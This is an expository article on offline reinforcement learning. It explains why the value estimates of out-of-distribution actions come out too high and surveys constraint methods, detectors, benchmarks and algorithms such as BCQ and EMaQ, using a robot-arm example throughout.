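# Detecting out-of-distribution actions in offline reinforcement learning

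## Offline reinforcement learning and what makes an action out of distribution

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions from a fixed record of earlier decisions and their results. Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, but the offline kind does not. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a setting in which the data is collected once and the program acts in the environment only after training has finished. This approach is attractive where experiments are expensive or dangerous, as in healthcare or driving. Its main technical difficulty is out-of-distribution (OOD) actions, which the record does not cover, so the program must estimate their consequences without data on them.

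In this example, a bottle blocks a robot arm's straight path to a cup. For months, human operators have steered the gripper around the bottle by remote control while a computer logged every movement.

### States, values and the backup

At each moment the arm is in a *state* $s$, which consists of its joint angles and the positions of the bottle and cup. It takes an *action* $a$. Real arms take several motor commands at once, but here the action is a single number, the gripper's sideways velocity, from −1 (hard left) to +1 (hard right). The arm then receives a *reward* $r$, which is 1 when the gripper closes on the cup and 0 otherwise, and moves to a next state $s'$. The log $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of these transitions $(s, a, r, s')$. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards,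 where a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ and the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a grasp ten steps away counts for $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90.

The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated discounted total from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a policy from then on. Q-learning, one of the two standard families of method, improves the estimate by repeating the Bellman backup:

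$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Each backup adds the logged reward to the discounted value of the best action in the next state, so repeated backups carry the value of a grasp back to the movements that led to it. When actions are continuous velocities, an algorithm can't find the best one by listing them all, so actor-critic methods, the other family, use two neural networks. The *actor* outputs an action $a'$ in state $s'$, and the *critic* estimates its Q-value. Training then adjusts the actor toward actions with higher estimated Q-values.

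Four of the five quantities in that backup come from the log. The fifth, $a'$, comes from the maximum or the actor and may be a velocity that no operator commanded in that situation. The critic still estimates its value by extrapolating. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), named the resulting mistake *extrapolation error* and added that complete coverage of states and actions is implausible in any practical setting. An online learner would try the velocity and discover the error. Offline, the error remains, and *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes how backups spread it to other estimates. Because the maximum favors overestimates, the values tend to be too high.

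### The behavior policy and its support

The *behavior policy*, $\pi_\beta$, is the rule that chose the logged actions. Usually nobody can write it down. The arm's operators have different habits, and one of them may go left only because the last attempt on the right knocked the bottle over. For that reason, Ni, Jain and colleagues let the behavior policy depend on the whole history of an episode in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Wu, Tucker and Nachum use a simpler convention in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They define $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$ as the distribution of actions given the state in the log, which exists however many people contributed to it. They then fit a *behavior model* to this distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the logged actions most probable.

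The *support* of the behavior policy in a state is the set of actions the policy takes there with probability (or density, for continuous actions) above a small threshold. An action is out of distribution in a state when it falls outside that support. For example, a hard swing to the left can be routine when a robot arm is at the edge of a table but out of distribution when the arm is next to a bottle.

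Ni and colleagues define support by the frequencies in the dataset and set it to the empty set for any state that the dataset lacks. A robot arm's state is a list of real numbers, such as a joint angle of 41.3027 degrees, and the same list will hardly ever recur exactly. So almost every logged state has only one recorded action, and almost every state the trained arm meets will have empty support. Support in a continuous problem therefore always has to be estimated from what operators did in similar states, and the modeler decides how similar those states must be.

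### Four ways to restrict the choice

Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sort the field's methods by the restriction they place on actions. Three of the restrictions replace the maximum over all actions in the backup by a maximum over a smaller set:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{support:}\quad & \{a : \pi_\beta(a \mid s) > \epsilon\} \\
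\text{sample:}\quad & \{a : (s,a) \in \mathcal{D}\} \\
\text{neighborhood:}\quad & \{\tilde a : \lVert \tilde a - a \rVert \le \delta \text{ for some } (s,a) \in \mathcal{D}\}
\end{aligned}$$

A *support constraint* allows any action that the behavior policy takes more often than the threshold $\epsilon$, no matter how much more often. A *sample constraint* allows only logged actions. A *neighborhood constraint* allows any action within a radius $\delta$ of a logged action. A *density constraint* applies to the policy as a whole and requires $D(\pi, \pi_\beta) \le \epsilon$, where $D$ measures the difference between two probability distributions and $\epsilon$ is now the limit on that difference.

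Suppose many runs pass through the same state just in front of the bottle. Operators go left 70 percent of the time, at velocities spread evenly from −0.7 to −0.5. They go right 29 percent of the time, at velocities between 0.5 and 0.7. The last 1 percent are slips of the hand, spread between 0.8 and 1. Nobody steers straight ahead, at 0, into the bottle. The log contains five of these actions: −0.62, −0.58, −0.55, 0.65 and one slip at 0.85. With a density threshold of 0.1 and a radius of 0.1, the three sets differ as follows.

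| Action | True density | Support | Sample | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.58, logged | 3.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| −0.65, typical but not logged | 3.5 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.52, typical but far from any logged action | 1.45 | yes | no | no |
| −0.47, just beyond what operators do | 0 | no | no | yes |
| 0.85, the logged slip | 0.05 | no | yes | yes |
| 0, into the bottle | 0 | no | no | no |

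All three prevent the arm from touching the bottle. They differ on borderline actions and on the slip, which the support constraint rejects as too rare even though the log includes its outcome.

A density constraint limits how often the arm may take each action. If the route on the right is shorter and earns more, a support constraint lets the arm go right every time. A density constraint might instead cap the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the operators' policy, which is the log-ratio of their probabilities averaged over the actions the new policy takes. With a cap of 0.5, the arm may go right at most about 77 percent of the time and must otherwise take the worse route, because its operators mostly did. Other measures can be too permissive. Total variation measures how much probability has moved, so a cap of 0.1 permits a policy that drives into the bottle one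 time in ten.

Mao and colleagues quantify the first of these drawbacks. They prove that if the KL divergence between the new and old policies is at most $2\epsilon$, the new policy's expected return exceeds the old one's by at most $2R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The bound is loose, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ no policy can earn a return above $100\,R_{\max}$, and the theorem gives a tighter limit than that only when the divergence is below roughly 0.00005.

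The other restrictions also have drawbacks. A support constraint is the least restrictive of the four in their account, but it needs an accurate model of $\pi_\beta$. The neighborhood constraint, which they propose, avoids that model and approximates the support when samples are dense enough. Sample constraints exclude good actions that are not in the log. In a continuous log, they would also leave only one action per state and nothing to compare it to if the networks did not generalize across similar states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) relies on this generalization. Its method, IQL, evaluates only logged actions, but its stated target is the maximum over every action with $\pi_\beta(a' \mid s') > 0$, which is a support constraint, so the categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest.

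Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, draw the map differently. They place support constraints, density constraints and weighted imitation of the log on one scale, through policies of the form

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)\,\pi_\beta(a \mid s)^{\lambda/\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how sharply the policy favors high values and $\lambda$ how much the logged frequencies count. At $\lambda = \alpha$ the result is a KL density constraint. A very large $\lambda$ amounts to copying the log. At $\lambda = 0$ the frequencies drop out, and since training still draws its actions from the log, only the support remains. Han and colleagues set the support threshold at exactly zero, which works on paper. Many behavior models, a bell curve for one, give every action some positive density,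 and under a zero threshold such a model would count the bottle as supported. A working detector needs a threshold above zero.

### Detectors, and what follows an alarm

A detector consists of a score for a state and action and a threshold that turns the score into an alarm. The score can be an estimated density or a distance to the data. Ran, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the distance to the nearest logged state-action pair. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, built DOSER on a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. DOSER adds noise to the proposed action, uses the network to remove it, and takes the distance between the result and the original action as the score. Wang and colleagues compute the same error on the training data and set the threshold at a chosen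 percentile. A threshold at the 99th percentile therefore flags one in a hundred logged actions. Users would also want to know how many unlogged actions go unflagged, which the percentile doesn't show.

When a detector flags an action, a designer can have the system block it. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) blocks unseen actions in advance. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) explains that BCQ samples candidate actions from a generative model of the dataset and so never considers unseen ones. A designer can also leave the action available but penalize its value. DOSER does this by lowering the Q-value of an OOD action that looks harmful toward the lowest return the task allows, which is 0 for the arm. Or the system can fall back on logged behavior by replacing the flagged action with one drawn from the behavior model, or hand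 control to an operator.

Flagging an action as out of distribution gives evidence that data are missing, but the action may still be good, so the flag alone does not determine how to treat it. Ni and colleagues argue that suppressing such actions has a drawback when the agent will keep learning after deployment, because actions pushed to near-zero probability are hard to recover later. Wang and colleagues give some flagged actions a bonus if a learned model of the environment predicts that they lead to a familiar state at least as valuable as the one reached by the best action supported by the data. The weakness of this approach is that the environment model has no data on the flagged action either.

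Which scores are possible depends on the behavior model.

A *Gaussian* model outputs a mean and a spread for each state. It is easy to sample from and has an exact density formula, but it has only one peak. Fitted to the five logged actions above, it peaks at −0.05, almost straight into the bottle, where nobody steers. A *conditional variational autoencoder* (CVAE) compresses an action, given the state, into a short random code and decodes it again. It generates actions easily but gives only a lower bound on the density, because the exact value would require a sum over all possible codes. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds its density estimate on a model of this family. A *normalizing flow* passes Gaussian noise through a chain of reversible transformations, and can both sample actions and compute their density exactly. A *diffusion model* samples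 by removing noise over many steps. The score that takes the least compute is the reconstruction error that DOSER uses, which is not a density; bounds and numerical approximations of the density take more compute. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a diffusion model as its density estimator, citing considerable errors in CVAE estimates. Even an exact density describes only the model's own distribution, which may be a poor match for what the operators did.

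### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence about these methods comes from two collections of simulated tasks. One is *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which pairs fixed datasets, typically of a million steps, with simulators for testing the trained policy. Its most used tasks involve making simple simulated bodies run or hop (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d). For these tasks, the "random" dataset comes from an untrained policy and "medium" from a half-trained one, while "medium-replay" contains all the data gathered in training the half-trained policy, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data in equal parts. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot is rewarded only when it reaches a goal in a maze, which requires joining pieces of different logged journeys. Other tasks use human demonstrations, as few as 25 per task for a simulated hand.

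D4RL reports a *normalized score*:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}.$$

For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the two reference returns as −280.18 and 12135.0. On that scale, the score of 47.4 that Mao and colleagues report for IQL on the medium dataset corresponds to a return of about 5,600. Some scores exceed 100 because the "expert" is just another trained agent. In AntMaze, the score is effectively the percentage of attempts that reach the goal, so a 60 there does not mean the same thing as a 60 in HalfCheetah.

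In 2020 Fu and colleagues found that, except on Hopper, algorithms did about as well on medium-expert data as on medium data, so the expert half added little. That has since changed. In Mao and colleagues' comparison, IQL scores 86.7 on the medium-expert HalfCheetah data. But the score measures only return, so a policy can score high while often choosing actions outside the data's support, if those actions happen to work well in the simulator. Fu and colleagues also warned that researchers had been tuning their methods in the simulator, which a truly offline user cannot do. They set some tasks aside for tuning so that others could serve as a fair test.

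*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a harder benchmark, with 8 types of environment and 85 datasets. Its robot arm stacks cubes, opens locked drawers and presses buttons to solve a light puzzle, and it learns from data collected by scripts that moved objects at random. The original version gives the agent a goal and measures its success rate over five goals per task. At release, all six reference methods scored 0 percent on the four-cube task. Park and colleagues also supplied 410 single-task variants, each with a fixed goal and an ordinary reward, which work on standard offline reinforcement learning now uses. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), for example, uses 50 of them, from five locomotion and five manipulation environments, as its standard set.

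## Why values of unlogged actions come out too high

Extrapolation errors can be positive or negative, depending on how the network generalizes to unlogged actions. The upward bias comes from choosing the highest estimate. Suppose ten unlogged velocities are all worth 0.5, and the critic's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.65 on average, an overestimate of about 0.15, even though the individual estimates are unbiased.

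The backup copies this overestimate into the value of the logged action that led to the state. The actor also shifts toward the overrated velocity, so later backups depend on it more. *SMAC* (2026) also describes this loop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the problem to the overestimation that already occurs in ordinary Q-learning.

### How far a small error can grow

Suppose the gripper has jammed against the edge of the table. Whatever command the arm receives, it stays where it is and earns 0, so every action has a true value of 0. The operators only ever sent the command 0 here, and the log shows the result many times over: reward 0, same state again. Now let the critic rate one unlogged command, a hard push at 1, higher than the logged one by a constant 0.1. The maximum always selects the push, so the logged action's value $Q$ changes by

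$$Q \leftarrow 0 + 0.99\,(Q + 0.1).$$

Starting from 0, the value rises to 0.099 after the first backup and 0.197 after the second. It reaches about 6.3 after a hundred backups and settles at 9.9, although no true value in the arm's task can exceed 1 if an attempt ends with the grasp. Once the value settles, the critic fits every transition in the log exactly, but its error is 99 times the original gap.

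A proportional gap is worse because the value can grow without limit. If the critic's estimate for the push is 2 percent higher than a positive value, each backup multiplies that value by $0.99 \times 1.02 = 1.0098$, so it doubles about every 71 backups. At this discount factor, any margin above roughly 1 percent causes such growth, while at 0.9 it would take more than 11 percent. Long-horizon tasks are therefore the most exposed, since they need a discount factor close to 1.

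Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put this accumulation into a general formula. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the distance between the estimate after $k$ backups and the best achievable value, and let $\delta_k(s,a)$ be the new error, the amount by which the estimate misses its own target in round $k$. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

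Each round shrinks the old errors by the discount factor and adds new ones. Training reduces $\delta_k$ only at logged states and actions. In the jammed arm, $\delta_k$ falls to 0 for the logged command but stays at 0.1 for the push. The formula therefore limits the total error to $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$ for the push and 9.9 for the logged command, and the example reaches both limits. The formula bounds only the size of the errors. They are positive because the maximum selects overestimated values.

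### Where the first error comes from

The growth needs an initial error to work on. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, list three causes.

One source of error is *absent data*. If the log has nothing near the action the policy would take in the next state, the value estimate for that action can be arbitrarily bad.

Another cause is *model bias*. The backup treats the frequencies of outcomes in the log as their true probabilities, which is wrong when outcomes are random and samples are few. If passing the bottle at velocity 0.65 knocks it over one time in ten, a log with three such passes has a 73 percent chance of containing no accident. When it contains none, the critic learns that the move is safe. Deterministic environments don't have this problem, because a single transition shows everything an action does in that state.

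The last cause is *training mismatch*. The usual loss counts every logged transition equally, so the critic fits best where the operators went most often. If a new policy always goes right, its value estimates at the bottle rest on only 29 percent of the data there. Reweighting the loss toward the new policy's actions helps only if the log contains some of them.

Detecting OOD actions addresses errors caused by missing data. Model bias and training mismatch can also distort the values of actions well within the support of the data, and no support constraint will remove this error.

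### Failure on good data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup tested how much this matters with DDPG, a standard actor-critic method, on the simulated one-legged Hopper. In each of three experiments, one agent collected the data and a second, with its own random starting weights, learned from that data and acted only during evaluation. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and a discount factor of 0.99, and estimated the true values by running the learned policy from a sample of stored states and actions.

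In the *final buffer* experiment, the first agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise added to its actions, and the second agent then learned from all the recorded data. The second agent did much worse than the first, and its value estimates were highly unstable, even though the noise was meant to help it by giving the data wide coverage. In the *imitation* experiment, a fully trained expert supplied a million transitions. The learner soon began choosing actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

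The *concurrent* experiment is the most informative. Both agents trained side by side for a million steps, using the same algorithm and the same growing dataset, but only the first agent acted in the environment to collect that data. Its value estimates were stable and it learned to hop, while the second agent did far worse in every trial. Poor data cannot explain this gap, because the first agent learned well from the same data.

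More data of the same kind doesn't fix the overestimation. Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, another standard method, on expert data from HalfCheetah and varied the number of samples. The returns were negative while the estimated Q-values were enormous and positive, and larger datasets did not close the gap. More data would have reduced ordinary overfitting, but extra expert transitions mostly repeat actions the log already covers and leave the rest of the action space as empty as before.

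Data from a uniformly random policy caused much less trouble in the same study, although such data contain hardly any good behavior. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the random policy taking every action with equal probability, which leaves no action out of distribution. On this account, a log of expert driving is riskier for naive Q-learning than a log of random driving, because the expert log doesn't show what happens after a mistake.

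### What the backup contributes, and what it doesn't

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games with a Q-learning agent instead of the actor-critic. The passive agent again generally failed, but its network strongly overestimated some values in only about 12 of the games, so overestimation probably doesn't fully explain the failures.

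Ostrovski and colleagues then removed the passive agent's own backups. In one variant, the passive network learned from targets computed by the active agent's networks, so both networks received the same sequence of targets. The passive network no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. In a harsher variant, they copied a trained agent, froze the original, and let the copy continue learning from data that the original generated. Although the copy started with good weights and data from its own policy, its performance collapsed quickly in most games. The same happened when they trained it by plain regression on observed returns, without backups. They conclude that backups amplify the failure but that its cause lies in how a network generalizes from a fixed distribution of data.

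A small example by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup shows how a policy can fail even when its value estimates for all logged actions are correct. The example has two states, A and B, and two actions, 0 and 1. The only reward is 1, for taking action 1 in A. The log contains one round of optimal behavior, in which action 1 leads from A to B and action 0 leads from B back to A. They apply an older method that estimates an action's value by averaging over logged examples of the same action in nearby states. With a single example of each action, the method assigns that example's value to both states. At $\gamma = 0.99$, action 1 gets 50.25 in both states and action 0 gets 49.75. Both numbers are correct for the logged pairs, but the policy also picks action 1 in B, where it earns nothing.

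Constraints have to keep unlogged actions out of both the backups and the final policy's choices. Keeping them out of the backups protects the values of logged actions, but if the final policy can still choose unlogged actions, a single overestimated value is enough to mislead it.

What backups add is persistence. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, treat the critic's error $\varepsilon(s,a)$ as a second reward. If the errors depend on the data and hardly at all on the policy under evaluation, the estimated value splits into two parts:

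$$\hat Q^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A policy trained against $\hat Q$ learns to exploit its errors as well as collect rewards, and the errors are largest where data are thin. Each round of improvement therefore tends to move the policy further from the log, where the errors can outweigh the rewards. "Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation" calls this *iterative error exploitation* and illustrates it with a grid that has one good state and many bad ones. The bad states' rewards average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, so a bad state that the log visits once has a 31 percent chance of showing a positive reward. It then keeps looking good for as long as the algorithm reuses the same log. In the paper's run, the policy was better after one round of improvement than after several.

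In an experiment on HalfCheetah, the critic trained alongside the policy overestimated the policy's values. Critics trained from scratch on separately sampled data showed no such bias for the same policies, though their squared error grew as the policies moved away from the behavior policy. Distance from the data thus makes estimates err more in both directions, and repeatedly optimizing against the same errors pushes the estimates up.

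### When the values run away

The jammed arm's value settled in one case and diverged in the other, and the difference lay in how the critic generalized. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, extend this to neural networks. Their tool is the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how strongly a training step at one input moves the prediction at another. For a network with parameters $\theta$ it is the inner product of two gradients:

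$$k(x,x') = \big\langle \nabla_\theta Q(x),\, \nabla_\theta Q(x') \big\rangle.$$

Take a single logged pair $x = (s,a)$, and let $x^* = (s',a')$ be the next state with the action the policy prefers there. The error to be reduced is $u = Q(x) - r - \gamma Q(x^*)$. A training step with a small learning rate $\eta$ changes $Q(x)$ by $-\eta\,u\,k(x,x)$, as intended. It also changes $Q(x^*)$ by $-\eta\,u\,k(x^*,x)$, because both predictions share parameters. The error after the step is therefore

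$$u_{\text{new}} = \big[\,1 + \eta\,\big(\gamma\,k(x^*,x) - k(x,x)\big)\big]\,u.$$

If $\gamma\,k(x^*,x)$ exceeds $k(x,x)$, each update moves the target further than the prediction, so the gap between them widens. Yue and colleagues call this *self-excitation*. In the jammed-arm example, if the critic has one adjustable weight and always rates the push 2 percent higher, $k(x^*,x)$ is 1.02 times $k(x,x)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the product $0.99 \times 1.02$ is greater than 1, so the bracket also exceeds 1 and the error grows. If the critic instead rates the push higher by a constant 0.1, the two kernel values are equal, and the error shrinks because $\gamma$ is below 1.

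For a whole dataset, the same calculation gives a matrix, $A = \gamma\,G(X^*,X) - G(X,X)$, where $G$ contains the kernel values between all the pairs. Training diverges if $A$ has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure (SEEM) and use it as a warning signal. In their experiments on D4RL tasks, SEEM turned positive in the runs that later diverged, and raising the discount factor increased it. The theory also predicts how the values grow during divergence. In one run with a two-layer network, they fitted a line to the inverse of the value between steps 450 and 500 and predicted a breakdown at step 605, where the network did fail.

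Large kernel values probably come from unlogged actions. Far from its training data, an ordinary network with ReLU activations behaves almost like a linear function, so a small change near the data becomes a larger change further out. In a two-dimensional example, a change at the point (0.1, 0.2) came with a change about 4.5 times as large at (4, 4). This effect is largest for extreme actions. Yue and colleagues observed that whenever values diverged, the preferred actions drifted to the border of the allowed range, which for the robot arm would mean moving at full speed to one side.

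Constraining the policy does not always prevent overestimation. Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2021), in *BRAC+*, prove that under certain assumptions about the critic's generalization, the policy's estimated value can rise at every iteration even while the policy's KL divergence from the behavior policy stays small. They penalize steep gradients of the Q-function. Yue and colleagues change the network by adding layer normalization (LayerNorm), which rescales each layer's activations to a standard mean and spread. Extreme inputs then no longer produce extreme activations, and in the two-dimensional example the kernel peaks at the reference point and fades with distance.

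On a Walker2d dataset, LayerNorm kept SEEM and the Q-values low. Weight normalization helped less, dropout and weight decay did little, and batch normalization left the values oscillating. When Yue and colleagues kept only 1 percent of the transitions in nine locomotion datasets, every method they tried diverged, including those that constrain the policy or deliberately lower the values. Adding LayerNorm raised the summed score of CQL, which lowers the values of unlogged actions, from 50 to 300, and that of TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term, from 70 to 228. LayerNorm made little difference with the full datasets.

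The theory assumes that the preferred actions and the direction of the kernel settle down after some point in training, which Yue and colleagues observed but could not explain. It also leaves out the slowly updated copy of the critic that most algorithms use to compute targets. Finally, it covers only divergence, and values can be wrong without diverging. The constant gap of 0.1 passes the eigenvalue test, yet the value ends at 9.9 instead of 0. Normalization can similarly keep estimates finite while leaving those for unlogged actions wrong.

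### What a trial would correct

If the jammed arm were learning online, it would try the push, earn no reward and remain stuck. That transition would join the data, so the critic would have to fit the push as well. Once its estimates for the two commands are equal, each backup multiplies them by 0.99, and an estimate of 10 falls to 0.1 after about 460 backups. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup point out that such errors can even be useful online, because they lead the agent to places it knows little about. Underestimates last longer, because an agent avoids actions it underrates and discovers those errors only if it explores deliberately.

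Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) observe in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline training provides no new transitions or rewards to correct the estimate. The policy learns to choose actions whose values are overestimated, whereas underestimating an action's value makes the agent miss an opportunity.

Ostrovski and colleagues found that giving the passive agent a larger store of the active agent's past data mostly delayed its decline. More randomness in the active agent's behavior helped more, because the data then included more of the actions that agent favored less. To measure how much of its own experience a learner needs, they then let the passive agent act as well and mixed its own transitions into its training batches. A 10 to 20 percent share of these transitions substantially reduced the gap between the two agents, and an equal mixture closed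 it.

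## Choosing only among actions a behavior model generates

One family of methods can keep an offline agent away from actions whose value estimates it cannot correct. These methods train a behavior model on the log, draw candidate actions from it, and use the critic to choose among them, so they don't need to score how out-of-distribution an action is or raise an alarm. If the model generates only actions that the operators would take, the value of steering into the bottle never enters a backup.

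### Batch-constrained Q-learning

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup introduced BCQ in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. It uses four networks: a CVAE that models the logged actions, a perturbation network and two critics. Each training round takes a batch of logged transitions and goes through these steps:

1. Train the CVAE to reconstruct each logged action from its code, with a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution.
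2. For each next state $s'$, draw $n$ random codes and decode them into $n$ candidate actions.
3. Let the perturbation network shift each candidate by at most $\Phi$.
4. Evaluate every shifted candidate $a_i$ with both critics and compute the target
$$y = r + \gamma \max_i \Big[\lambda \min_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i) + (1-\lambda) \max_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i)\Big].$$
5. Train both critics toward $y$, and train the perturbation network to make shifts that raise the Q-value.

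When it acts, BCQ generates and shifts candidates in the same way and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

The weight $\lambda$ makes the target mildly pessimistic. Suppose the two critics both estimate one candidate action's value at 0.6, but estimate another's at 0.9 and 0.3. Both candidates average 0.6, but at $\lambda = 0.75$ the first counts as 0.6 and the second as 0.45. The critics' estimates tend to differ more where data is scarce, so the target favors actions that lead to states that are well represented in the data.

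The number of candidates $n$ and the maximum shift $\Phi$ determine how far BCQ's actions can differ from those in the log. BCQ imitates the operators when it has one candidate and no shift, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when it has many candidates and a shift as wide as the whole action range. Shifting the candidates lets BCQ reach better nearby actions with only a few of them, but it can also push them outside the support of the data. For example, a shift of 0.05 turns a velocity of −0.51 into −0.46, which no operator uses in front of the bottle.

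Fujimoto, Meger and Precup tested BCQ in the three experiments where DDPG had failed, and in a fourth with 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30 percent of the time and added noise to its actions the rest of the time. BCQ was the only method they tested that matched or beat the data-collecting policy in all four, and its value estimates stayed stable. Plain imitation did better than BCQ on the pure expert data.

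### What the guarantee covers

The paper's guarantee applies to a simpler version of the algorithm, which stores a separate value for each of finitely many states and actions. With learning rate $\eta$, its update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')\Big).$$

This is a sample constraint, because the maximum covers only actions logged in $s'$. The algorithm converges to the best policy that uses only logged state-action pairs if the environment is deterministic, the log is *coherent*, and the algorithm keeps revisiting every logged transition and lowers its learning rate suitably. A log is coherent if every next state also appears as a state with a logged action, unless the episode ends there, so a log of complete episodes is always coherent. The resulting values contain no extrapolation error, since every value in a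 target belongs to a logged pair and a deterministic environment rules out model bias.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup conclude that the learned policy matches or beats the behavior policy from any logged state, but their theorem supports this only if the log contains every action the behavior policy might take. Suppose an operator takes a good action nine times in ten in some state, but the log contains only one visit to that state, when the operator took a bad action. The learned policy can only repeat the bad action there, so it does worse than the operator. The guarantee also doesn't extend to the neural version, which samples actions from a CVAE instead of checking that they are in the log.

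### The best of N samples

Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, removed the perturbation network. Their backup draws $N$ actions from the behavior model $\mu$ and keeps the best:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, \mathbb{E}_{a_1,\dots,a_N \sim \mu(\cdot \mid s')}\Big[\max_i Q(s',a_i)\Big].$$

The agent acts by the same rule, so it needs no separate actor network. For finite problems, Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that repeated backups converge to the true Q-values of this best-of-$N$ policy. At $N=1$, these are the Q-values of the behavior policy. Increasing $N$ never makes the policy worse, and in the limit it becomes the best policy within the support of $\mu$. At finite $N$, it falls short of that best policy by at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest gap in any state between the value of the best supported action and the expected value of the best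 of $N$ draws.

The theorems use exact values and treat $\mu$ as the true behavior policy. A learned model also generates some actions that no operator would take, and a larger $N$ makes it more likely that the critic will see one. If a region holds a share $p$ of the model's samples, at least one of $N$ candidates falls there with probability $1-(1-p)^N$:

| Candidates | Region with 29% of samples | Region with 1% | Region with 0.1% |
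|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 82% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 97% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

The operators pass the bottle on the right 29 percent of the time, so five candidates usually include that route. If 1 percent of samples fall in an unreliable region, a set of ten candidates includes an action from that region about one time in ten, and a set of a thousand almost always does. The agent then selects such an action whenever the critic rates it above the rest.

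The effect on backups can be large even when $N$ is small. In the jammed-arm example, the value of the logged command settles at 9.9 instead of 0 if every backup includes the overrated push. If 1 percent of the model's samples are pushes, the value settles at 9.9 times the probability that a candidate set contains a push. The value is then about 0.95 with ten candidates, 6.3 with a hundred and 9.9 with a thousand.

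Ghasemipour and colleagues call $N$ an implicit regularizer for this reason. They tried values from 5 to 400 on D4RL's locomotion tasks. On some datasets, returns rose with $N$, as the theory predicts. On the medium-expert datasets, returns tended to fall as $N$ grew, which they took as a sign of remaining errors in the critic. On others, returns changed erratically. Five candidates were often enough for a large gain. On the random HalfCheetah data, picking the best of five random actions at each step raised the return from about 0 to 2,000. No value of $N$ produced any success in the medium and large AntMaze mazes.

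### Better samplers

The results depended on the choice of behavior model. Ghasemipour and colleagues used an autoregressive model, which generates an action one dimension at a time, each conditioned on the ones before. When they substituted a CVAE, scores fell below published results for an earlier method in most cases, and they never rose steadily with $N$. Yet the two models earned almost identical returns when each acted on its own samples without choosing among them. A policy that takes one bad action in a hundred may lose little return, but a hundred samples from it will include a bad action most of the time, and taking the maximum can select it. Ghasemipour and colleagues point to a mismatch in the CVAE, where the codes of the training actions don't fill the normal distribution used for sampling, so some random codes fall where the decoder had no training.

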